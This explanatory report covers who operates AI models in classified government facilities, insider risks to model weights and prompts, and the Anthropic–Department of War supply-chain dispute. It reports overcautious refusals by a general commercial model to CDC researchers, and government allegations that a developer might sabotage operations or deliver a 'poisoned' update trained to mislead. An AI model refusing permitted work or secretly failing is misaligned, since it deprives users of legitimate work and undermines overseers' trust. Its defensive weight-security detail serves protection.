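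The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusals to CDC researchers when it accepted that Claude might be unreliable in an operation. The California court instead attributed the CDC's trouble to the choice of product, since the agency had a general commercial model when it might have had Claude Gov.

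The California court's explanation is more useful for deciding who should operate a model. A model that its developer prepared for the general public will treat an epidemiologist's questions about dangerous pathogens as suspicious. An integrator that knew the agency's work could have predicted this and asked for a different version, or at least tested a few hundred typical questions before opening the service. Those steps require no understanding of the model's weights, but they do require familiarity with the agency's questions, which the host's staff are more likely to have than the developer's.

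### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google's documentation for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which can run Google's AI models on the customer's premises, describes the host's side in more detail. The datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* promises a "fully managed cloud experience". Google's engineers would manage an ordinary cloud remotely, but the people managing this one have to be on the customer's side of the air gap.

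Google divides them into three groups. The table gives examples of what each group may do. Some come from the documentation for the portable version, and a customer may divide the work differently.

| Group | What it manages | Examples of its permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators | The hardware, the underlying cluster and the life cycle of each customer organisation | Install upgrades and patches; use monitoring and logging services; set up destinations for audit logs |
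| Platform administrators | One organisation's resources and its projects | View backups of the platform's audit logs; grant permissions to manage pre-trained AI services; manage storage |
| Application operators | Individual projects | Set access rules for a project; add or replace software images; edit dashboards |

Under the principle of least privilege, which Google Cloud says its access controls follow, each account should have only the permissions its tasks require. The model's operators therefore include both platform administrators, who can decide who manages an AI service without having the right to patch the machine it runs on, and infrastructure operators, who can take that machine out of service without necessarily having the right to read a project's files.

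Google defines these groups by their work and doesn't specify who employs them. Infrastructure operators could work for Google, a partner company or the customer, depending on the contract. The other two groups will usually be closer to the customer. Google Cloud's *Predefined role descriptions for AOs* describes an application operator as a member of the development team inside the platform administrator's organisation. An agency could therefore manage its own projects and permissions while a contractor maintained the racks.

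This division of work determines how support can operate without a remote connection. The infrastructure operators have the monitoring and logging permissions, so they investigate hardware and cluster faults first. If they can't solve a fault, they have to export a description of it that the security rules allow, and Google's specialists work from that. Any patch comes back by the controlled route, and the operators install it. If Google supplies the infrastructure operators, its people on site can inspect the fault directly, but they face the same restrictions when consulting colleagues outside.

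A small site may not have enough staff to keep the groups separate, but Google's scheme still lets a customer list the accounts in each group, ask who employs the account holders, and remove any permission that nobody needs.

### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

Two of the US armed services have built their own chatbots. These projects are the best public evidence of what government teams can do without a frontier developer on site, although neither involved running a developer's most secret weights.

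The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024. The name comes from NIPRNet, the military's network for unclassified information. The laboratory says it built the chatbot on Dark Saber, its platform that brings together airmen and Space Force guardians who develop software, and that units paid nothing extra for it. NIPRGPT could answer questions and draw on documents. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms that it had an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of a system's security risks.

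NIPRGPT had 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. In April 2025, however, the Army blocked it from its networks. An authority to operate from one military service evidently did not oblige another to accept the risk. A government-run model can also lose users to a government competitor as well as to a commercial one.

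The evidence on quality is anecdotal. In Defense Acquisition (2025), a Space Force team describes using NIPRGPT to write code and work tickets. The team's systems did not connect easily to an AI model, so a person had to debug and refine the code by hand, with tools as basic as WordPad. The team still found the exercise valuable. Old military software contributed as much to its difficulties as the model did, so a better model would have removed only some of them.

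NIPRGPT closed on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that NIPRGPT had been a "pathfinder" whose usage data informed the department's wider plans (*Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*). Government operation had protected users from a supplier's withdrawal, but their own department could still shut the tool down. DefenseScoop reported that they would lose their chat histories, that uploaded files would not move automatically to the new platform, and that the Air Force had provided no export tool.

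NIPRGPT's replacement, GenAI.mil, relies on commercial models. It opened with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. GenAI.mil gained users far faster than NIPRGPT had, but that is weak evidence that the commercial models were better, because GenAI.mil was open to the whole department and the defence secretary personally invited everyone to use it.

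The Army's CamoGPT has lasted longer. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built a prototype from an open-source model in June 2024 and designed the system so it could switch between models, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. In January 2026, after GenAI.mil launched, the Army told DefenseScoop (2026) that it had no plans to turn CamoGPT off.

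The team that ran it had eight members. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* lists three active-duty service members, four contracted software developers and a contracted technical lead, so contractors were the majority on what would usually be described as the Army's own project. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, said that roles were fluid and that everyone contributed code. Eight people working this way can move quickly, but they can hardly maintain the fine division of permissions that Google describes.

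CamoGPT also works on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. The 41st Field Artillery Brigade tested it there to help plan which targets to strike, and compared its proposals with those of human planners. The brigade reported both "promise and limitations" on DVIDS, the military's media service. The Marine Corps authorised its own people to use CamoGPT too. Its *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* warns that such systems are experimental and can produce "entirely incorrect results", and makes users responsible for checking the output. These sources show that a small government team can offer a working service on a classified network, but they provide little evidence of how good its answers were.

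Doyle said the team did not train models and simply hosted ones that companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had published. He wanted one trained for the Army, which would understand its acronyms and doctrine better. Although the Army had full access to the weights of the models it hosted, the integration center later worked with an outside company, EdgeRunner AI, to produce a model for the Army. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, EdgeRunner tuned the model on Army data, including data from CamoGPT, for use on air-gapped machines.

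With published weights of this kind, usually called open weights, theft of the original model is not a concern, because a CamoGPT administrator who copied it would have only what anyone can download. The host also doesn't need the developer's cooperation to move a model to a new machine or keep an old version. Users' prompts remain as sensitive as before, and a tuned version may be sensitive too, if someone could extract Army data from it. But a host that insists on open weights can't use Claude or any other model whose developer keeps its weights private.

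### Continuity, local knowledge and slower repairs

Civil servants and soldiers, unlike contractors, can accept risk on the government's behalf. They decide whether a system receives its authority to operate and whether a new model is good enough for the mission. They are also likely to know the users and their goals. But service members move between posts, and a team with three of them can lose much of its military experience in one summer. CamoGPT's team was seeking to make it a program of record, a status that would give the project its own place in the military budget and help it survive staff changes.

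Integrator staff know the platform that connects the model to the agency's data. The integrator can sometimes replace the model without making users learn a new system, which is useful when a developer leaves or an official removes the developer. The agency then depends on the integrator instead of the developer. The integrator's administrators may be the only people who understand how the parts fit together, and they have no obligation to stay once the contract ends.

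Faults are harder to trace when more companies stand between the user and the model's developer. For example, the contractor Ask Sage provides the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace under a contract worth up to $49 million, with a five-year ordering period, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. The workspace offers models through Microsoft's and Amazon's government clouds, as well as Gemini, Mistral and several open-source models. A soldier who gets a bad answer from an OpenAI model there may have to complain to Ask Sage, which asks Microsoft, which asks OpenAI. The cloud staff can tell whether the machines are working, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a summary of an Army report is good.

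Host staff can probably fix the most common causes of an interruption fastest, such as a failed disk, an expired certificate or a full log, because they know the building and already have accounts. They are at a disadvantage with faults in the model's behaviour, which may be rarer but take longer to explain. For example, they can show that a refusal comes from the weights without being able to say why.

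A host can narrow this gap in expertise before a fault occurs. It can pay the developer to train its administrators, keep a library of unclassified prompts that reproduce known faults, and have a second model ready. CamoGPT's team of eight shows that routine operation doesn't require a large staff, but its models had public weights that outside engineers could examine without a clearance. For a closed model such as Claude Gov, only the developer's researchers are likely to know the weights well enough to explain a stubborn fault, regardless of who operates the model.

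## Insider exposure under each arrangement

A dishonest insider working with a model in a classified facility might try to steal the developer's weights or the customer's classified prompts and outputs. A staffing plan can protect one and endanger the other, so it makes little sense to call a plan safer without saying which it protects.

### Who can reach the weights and who can reach the prompts

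The developer keeps the original weights and sends the customer a copy, so the administrators of the classified data centre might steal the model, as might people at the developer's headquarters. The prompts and outputs exist only on the customer's side of the air gap, so the developer's staff cannot read them if they stay outside.

Giving a developer's engineer an account inside the facility creates a new risk to the prompts, unless someone else loses access at the same time. It adds less risk to the weights if the engineer could already reach them at headquarters, but many probably couldn't. A company that hires someone for an active clearance may never have given that person access to the original weights, in which case the posting newly exposes both the prompts and the weights to them.

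With Claude Gov, Anthropic's staff add almost nothing to the exposure of prompts, since on the undisputed evidence they cannot see the prompts. The people best placed to take Anthropic's weights from the site are administrators at the integrator, the cloud provider or the department. Under OpenAI's agreement, the company's staff would probably read some prompts, because they would need flagged cases to improve the classifiers. These readers would be in addition to the administrators of the machines that hold the weights.

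The table shows what each group could probably access in a conventional deployment. The entries are inferred from each group's work, and a contract or confidential computing could change any of them.

| Staff | Weights | Prompts and outputs | Main advantage as a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrators | Yes, from memory, storage or backups | Yes | Know the building and which secrets matter |
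| Integrator's platform staff | Only if they run the serving software | Yes, through applications and logs | Know how the model connects to the agency's data |
| Cloud provider's staff | Yes | Yes | Know the machines, and may have accelerators elsewhere |
| Developer's engineers on site | Depends on their permissions | At least the flagged prompts, if they tune filters | Know how to run and alter the model |
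| Developer's staff at headquarters | Some can reach the originals | No, unless someone exports them | Know how the developer made the model |

A thief needs little skill to profit from stolen weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), running them requires computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights. A host administrator who knows nothing about training could sell the files to someone who has both. The developer's engineer is better equipped to modify the stolen model, for example by removing its refusals or training it for a new purpose.

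The host's staff know better than a visiting engineer which prompts are sensitive. An intelligence agency's administrator, for example, may recognise the one prompt in ten thousand that identifies a source. The engineer's lack of this knowledge offers little protection, because a foreign intelligence service could take the whole log and sort it itself.

Model weights and prompts also differ in size. Frontier weights fill terabytes, according to RAND, which makes copying them easier to notice. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours, though the copy fits on a pocket-sized drive. A damaging prompt may be only one sentence long, so a person can memorize it and take it out of the facility.

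Removing an administrator's account protects future prompts, but the administrator can still disclose what they remember of prompts they have already read. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. Of the 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had seen earlier.

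The motives for espionage in Herbig's study could arise among either the developer's engineers or the host's staff. Among the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. Sixty per cent volunteered without being recruited, and 68 per cent received no payment.

Some insider motives depend on the employer. A rival company has more reason to offer a senior job to a developer's engineer than to a host's night-shift administrator. An engineer who joined a developer because of its limits on military use might leak a prompt that seems to violate them. Employers can have motives too, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon host other companies' models while developing their own. Most executives at such a company would not think stealing a customer's weights was worth the risk of prosecution and losing the cloud business. But an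 ordinary background check on an administrator would not reveal the risk that an executive might order the theft.

### The effect of adding and removing people

A simple formula helps in comparing staffing plans. Suppose that each person with access has the same chance p of stealing or leaking something in a given year, and that nobody's behaviour depends on anyone else's. With n people over t years, the chance of at least one incident is

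P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The term in brackets is the chance that one person stays honest for one year. Raising it to the power nt gives the chance that everybody stays honest throughout, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that somebody doesn't. For two groups with different rates, the number subtracted from one is the product of each group's chance that everyone in it stays honest.

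In this invented example, a host has 40 administrators, each with a 0.05 per cent chance of an incident in a year, and the developer offers six engineers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. The period is three years.

| Who has access | Calculation | Chance of an incident in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 host administrators | 1 − 0.9995^120 | 5.8% |
| 40 host administrators and 6 developer engineers | 1 − 0.9995^120 × 0.999^18 | 7.5% |
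| 20 host administrators and 6 developer engineers | 1 − 0.9995^60 × 0.999^18 | 4.7% |

Adding the developer's engineers to an unchanged host team raises the insider risk unless the engineers pose no risk at all. Six engineers who each pose a 0.1 per cent risk add as much as 12 administrators who each pose a 0.05 per cent risk, so about 12 administrators must lose access before the total risk falls. That number would be six if the engineers were as trustworthy as the administrators, and 30 if they were five times as risky.

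Administrators lose access only when their permissions are revoked, because one who moves to other duties and keeps the old account still counts towards n. A host could also easily add six engineers and revoke nobody's access, since the existing administrators still have to run the rest of the data centre.

The calculation has to be done separately for each asset. Suppose all 40 administrators can reach both the weights and the prompts. The six engineers then arrive with access to both, and 20 administrators lose access to the weights but keep access to the prompts, perhaps because they also maintain the log servers. The chance of an incident involving the weights falls from 5.8 to 4.7 per cent, while the chance of one involving the prompts rises from 5.8 to 7.5 per cent. The developer would call this change a success, but the customer would have good reason to object to the added risk to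 the prompts.

Nobody knows the real rates. If both invented rates were ten times too low, the chance of a theft with the original 40 administrators would be about 45 per cent. If both were ten times too high, it would be 0.6 per cent. The break-even point would stay at about 12 in either case, because it depends on the ratio between the two rates. This makes the formula more useful for comparing plans than for predicting thefts.

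The rate of known espionage is much lower than the example's one in 2,000 for invented administrators. In Herbig's group from 1990 to 2015, 37 people held a clearance when they began spying, or about 1.4 a year. Roughly four million people held clearances in the mid-2010s, so that is around one known offender a year for every three million of them. This rate is best treated as a floor, because it leaves out everyone who escaped detection and because most people with clearances can reach far less than a systems administrator can.

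The risk of theft may also be linked between colleagues. A lax employer may vet a whole team badly, or one recruiter may approach several members. If 40 people were so closely linked that either all of them stole or none did, the three-year chance of an incident in the example would drop to 0.15 per cent, but any incident would involve the entire team. For a given average rate of theft, such links make an incident less likely but much worse, because colleagues who act together can approve each other's requests and hide each other's actions.

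The formula also treats all incidents as equally harmful. An operator who leaks one flagged prompt does less harm than an administrator who copies the weights and a year of logs. In the example, replacing 20 administrators with six engineers removes an expected 0.01 incidents a year and adds 0.006. If an engineer's incident does, on average, more than about 1.7 times the damage of an administrator's, the expected damage rises even though the chance of an incident falls. A developer's engineer who knows how to retrain the model might well do that much more damage with stolen weights, though the host's administrators might do more damage with stolen prompts.

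### Insiders from four kinds of employer

Officials and companies sometimes talk as if one employer's staff were naturally safer. Each likely candidate has at least one embarrassing case.

In an article on insider threats, Lint, a retired security director for the US Army, describes Edward Snowden as a former NSA contractor. But Snowden, who gave a large number of NSA documents to journalists in 2013, had been a CIA employee before he worked for contractors, so his last employer doesn't reliably show where any weakness in his vetting began.

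Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, stole the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks published material about them the next year. According to prosecutors, the CIA had revoked his administrator rights, but he used a session he had kept open to restore them, then copied the tools from a backup. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. His case shows that any plan to reduce exposure by removing administrators has to cover open sessions and backups as well as the named account.

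Linwei Ding joined Google, an AI developer, as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying files about three years later. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, a different kind of secret from the weights. During that time he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another. Prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's identification card several times so that he appeared to be at the office while he was in China.

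A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and on 1 September sentenced Ding to just under a year. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

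On an air-gapped network, Ding could not have uploaded anything to a personal cloud account. He would have had to carry the files out, which a guarded facility has a better chance of stopping. Ding also received a lighter sentence than Schulte. Their crimes were very different, but a would-be thief might conclude that stealing a company's secrets is far less dangerous than stealing the government's. Someone who stole weights from a military site could expect harsher treatment if prosecutors showed that he had also broken the rules on classified systems or meant to help a foreign state.

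The fourth case began with a vendor. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced the model's limited release. The report relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

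Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and said it had found no breach beyond that environment (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Bloomberg's source had said that the group could still use the model. Anthropic later said it had revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin by California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. The reported offence was using the model without permission, which is less serious than copying its weights. Still, a whole group apparently gained access through one contractor, and a count of authorised users would not have included the others.

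In three of the four cases, the insider took the secrets of the organisation where he worked. Snowden and Schulte took government secrets, and Ding took a developer's. These two kinds of secrets are usually held separately, but a frontier model on a classified network puts both within reach of the same administrators.

### Why counts of spies do not settle the matter

Herbig's study gives the employment of known offenders at the time of their offences. She divided them by when they began.

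| Employment | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformed military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Civil servants | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Jobs unrelated to espionage | 16% | 20% | 30% |
| Unknown | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The table shows that three-quarters of the latest group were civilians, though she calls them civil servants in her summary. Of the 67 offenders, 15 were civil servants in the ordinary sense and 14 were contractors.

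Herbig's table doesn't give the number of civil servants and contractors who had similar access, so those nearly equal numbers of offenders don't establish that the two groups were equally risky. Comparing their risk requires dividing the number of offenders in each group by the group's size. To use invented sizes, if there had been 300,000 such contractors and 600,000 such civil servants, the contractors' rate would have been nearly twice as high. If the sizes were reversed, it would have been less than half as high.

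The rise in the contractors' share of cases has the same problem. Herbig thinks the rise likely reflects the government's expanded hiring of contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also gave contractors a larger share of the clearances. More contractors would produce more cases even if they were as honest as before. Contractors may also have become less reliable, but their share of cases can't show whether they did.

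The figures are a poor fit for AI deployments in other ways. Forty-three per cent of the latest group held no clearance when they began, and the study includes crimes such as breaking export controls, which have little to do with running a server. A developer's forward-deployed engineer, an integrator's administrator and a cloud provider's technician would all probably count as government contractors in her table, so the category mixes the people an agency has to choose between.

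INSA (2021), a US association for intelligence and national security, quotes a similar figure from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who found that insiders were known or suspected to be behind about 23 per cent of electronic crimes. This is also a share of crimes, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular insider will commit one.

An agency could get better evidence from its own systems by recording how many people at each employer hold each permission, and how often they break access rules, copy unusual amounts of data or keep accounts they no longer need. These events are much more common than espionage, so an agency would have enough of them to compare employers within a few years. They are only a rough substitute for counting espionage cases, since a careful spy may break no visible rule until the theft.

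### Limiting who can reach the weights

The evidence doesn't favour either employer, so the stronger case is for giving fewer people access, whoever employs them. RAND, which consulted more than 30 experts, recommends this for model weights. It describes five levels of security, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

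RAND recommends that, at SL3, AI developers keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, reduce the number of people authorised to access them, and have staff monitor sensitive operations. It also recommends an insider-threat programme and a requirement for more than one person to authorise sensitive actions. The advice is for developers, but it lists on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, as one of the environments that need protection.

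The experts disagreed strongly about how small the authorised group must be. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to "the low tens". Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The hypothetical site's 40 administrators would exceed the low tens even without counting staff at the developer's headquarters.

RAND would ease this conflict by letting people work with the weights only through a restricted interface. An administrator on the night shift might have commands to load the approved model, restart it and run a set of test questions. The program behind those commands would read the weights but return only a status message or an answer, so the administrator could do the job without being able to copy the files. A site that adopted this could keep all 40 administrators while only a handful counted towards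 n for the weights. That handful would have to include the people who maintain the interface, because they could add a command that copies the files.

The same approach is harder to apply to prompts, because an engineer who tunes a filter usually has to read what it blocked. The host can show only the flagged prompts, remove names first, or supply harmless substitutes, but each measure reduces the speed and insight that justified having the engineer there.

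For stronger protection, RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. The limit relies on the model's answers being much smaller than its weights. At one megabyte a second, the system could send a great deal of text, but a terabyte would take more than 11 days to leave. The experts disagreed about whether such limits would work and whether they would harm legitimate use. A limit on the network connection would not protect against a technician who removed a drive.

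RAND's SL5 is the only one of its security levels that requires supervised access for everyone and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material. A classified facility may therefore guard the weights against physical theft better than the developer's own offices, which is an advantage of placing a copy there. But Snowden and Schulte both took their material from places that handled Top Secret information, so a host should not assume that its classification rules make the other measures unnecessary.

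*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to its earlier work on model weights, covers how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts consulted for the study rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless talk, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. The main remedy is to compartmentalise the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

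Engineers sent to the host's site take some of this knowledge with them. An engineer who spends six months explaining odd behaviour to the host's staff will probably reveal how the company trains and serves its models. Keeping the engineers at home avoids that, but a host that runs the model itself needs thorough documentation, and documents are easier to copy than an engineer's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The developer could limit what its engineers can reveal by sending people who know the deployed product well but have never worked on training its successor.

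### Whom a developer counts as an insider

The developer must also decide whether its promises about insiders cover the host's staff. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, as quoted by INSA, count employees, contractors and business partners with direct access as insiders. By that definition, Palantir's administrators are insiders to Anthropic, and Anthropic's visiting engineers are insiders to the NSA.

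Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version of May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. The standard aimed to provide strong protection against criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, among others. It excluded insiders working for a hostile state and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those with persistent access to systems that process the weights, or the ability to request temporary access. The administrators who matter most in a classified deployment have this kind of access, so the standard did not cover the threat they could pose.

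The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, and the company has said that it made no exceptions for cloud deployments. But readers disagreed about whether a partner's employees counted as "insiders." If they did, the promise of protection excluded every cloud technician who could reach the right machines. If they did not, Anthropic was promising strong protection against members of corporate espionage teams even when they had physical access to the hardware.

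Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so a customer should ask whom the company now counts as an insider, since the term can cover several hundred people without making that clear. OpenAI has been recruiting on-site security engineers who can monitor for insider threats, which suggests that it expects such threats outside its own offices too.

### Training on classified data

So far the weights and the prompts have been separate files, even when one administrator could reach both. The Department of War has discussed a plan that would combine the developer's model with the customer's classified data. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that companies such as OpenAI or xAI could train military versions of their models on classified material. Up to that point, the models could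 read classified documents to answer questions but did not learn from them.

Training a model to predict text stores some of the text's content in the model's weights. If that text included surveillance reports, a thief who copied the weights would have both a frontier model and some of what the reports contained. He could question the model on his own machines for as long as he liked, without filters or logging.

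A model trained on secret reports would be an unreliable archive of them. It may repeat some passages almost word for word, mix others together and fill gaps with false details. That makes it less useful to a spy than the original reports, but it also makes the damage from a theft harder to assess. Investigators can try to list the documents missing after an ordinary leak, but they could not know which secrets a thief would manage to extract from a stolen model, and would probably have to treat all its training material as compromised.

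Ordinary users would also become a source of exposure. A system that looks up documents can check whether a user may see a report before giving it to the model, but there is no such check on what the model learned in training. The host would have to limit the model to people cleared for all of its training material, or train separate versions for separate compartments, which would mean more copies to guard and more administrators to do it.

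Under the reported plan, the department would keep ownership of the data, training would take place in accredited data centres, and cleared company staff would get access to the data only in rare cases. This would protect the department's secrets from the developer's engineers, but those engineers know best how to train the model. If the department's staff did the training instead, the developer would have to give them tools and methods that it normally keeps to itself, along with fuller access to the weights than running the model requires. Whichever side did the training would get deeper access to the other's secrets.

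Some training methods store the changes to a model's weights in a separate, much smaller file, which the serving software combines with the original weights when it loads the model. The host could then store the file containing its secrets apart from the developer's weights and assign each to different administrators. A thief would need both files to get answers from the trained model. But the small file would be easier to smuggle out, and both would still have to be in the same machine's memory while the model ran.

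According to the defence official behind the report, the department would first test the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. A theft at that stage could still expose the developer's weights but few government secrets. The trial would therefore be a good time to record who needs access to the training machines, and to remove everyone else's access before the classified data arrives.

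## Who controls the model's behaviour and availability

A developer can influence a model inside a classified facility without sending anyone there, because it shaped the model's responses during training. An on-site administrator can stop the model but often can't make it answer a question it refuses. The customer's control over the model therefore depends on four separate powers: shaping the model in training, changing its filters and settings after deployment, seeing how people use it, and withdrawing updates, staff or the service itself.

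### The four powers under OpenAI's agreement and Claude Gov

During training, the developer chooses the material and rewards some answers over others, which largely determines what the model refuses and how readily it expresses uncertainty. The host can modify this behaviour with standing instructions, or with further training if the developer allows it and the site has the necessary chips.

A filter such as a classifier can block an answer the model would have given, but it can't supply one the model withholds. Even with every filter removed, users still get the model as the developer trained it.

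A developer that can't see how people use its model can't tell whether they respect the limits it sets. Either side can withdraw. The developer can stop sending new models or recall its engineers, and the customer can remove the model. The table lists withdrawing updates and staff separately from stopping the running model, because a developer may be able to do the first but not the second.

| Power | OpenAI's agreement with the department | Claude Gov |
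|---|---|---|
| Shaping the model in training | OpenAI | Anthropic, but the department tests each new model and can decline it |
| Changing filters and settings | OpenAI for the safety stack; not public for the servers | The department and its contractors |
| Seeing how people use it | OpenAI in part, if its cleared staff review flagged requests | The department and its contractors |
| Withdrawing updates or staff | OpenAI | Anthropic, for new models and advice |
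| Stopping the running model | Not public | The department and its contractors |

The entries for OpenAI rely on the company's own summary of its contract, while those for Claude Gov rely on undisputed court evidence, which is stronger. Both developers control training, but OpenAI appears to have kept the ability to do and see much more after delivery than Anthropic ever could.

Permission under the contract is separate from all these powers. Emil Michael told the court that, at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Claude's behaviour would not have changed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California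 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

### From the "any lawful use" memo to the designation

The dispute began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions so that the department and its contractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons without human involvement, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

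On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in each one. Under this provision, a supplier could not use its contract to restrict lawful uses of a model. The model could still refuse a lawful request because of its training or a filter, and the provision did not settle who could make it comply.

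Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, as the court later observed, because the first treated Anthropic's product as a danger to remove and the second treated it as essential.

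Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and similar users. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

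The justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. But the evidence on Claude Gov showed that Anthropic could not change settings after deployment or shut the model down.

The government dropped this claim after about three weeks. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update, a new model trained to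 fail or mislead.

### The California ruling

The first statute, section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She read the statute as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks.

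The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that many suppliers of military software could hide something harmful in an update. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. It cited the company's public statements, its contract position and an executive's question about the use of Claude in one operation. Lin found no reason in any of these to expect sabotage.

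She relied on the department's power to test and decline each new Claude model when she addressed the danger of poisoned updates. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything.

Lin also found that the department had skipped steps required by Congress and its own regulations. It had produced no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin considered this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile saboteur. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.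 Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on parts of other claims.

Lin's ruling struck down the designation and the order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She wrote that the department remained "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could still remove Claude through ordinary procurement. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

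### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

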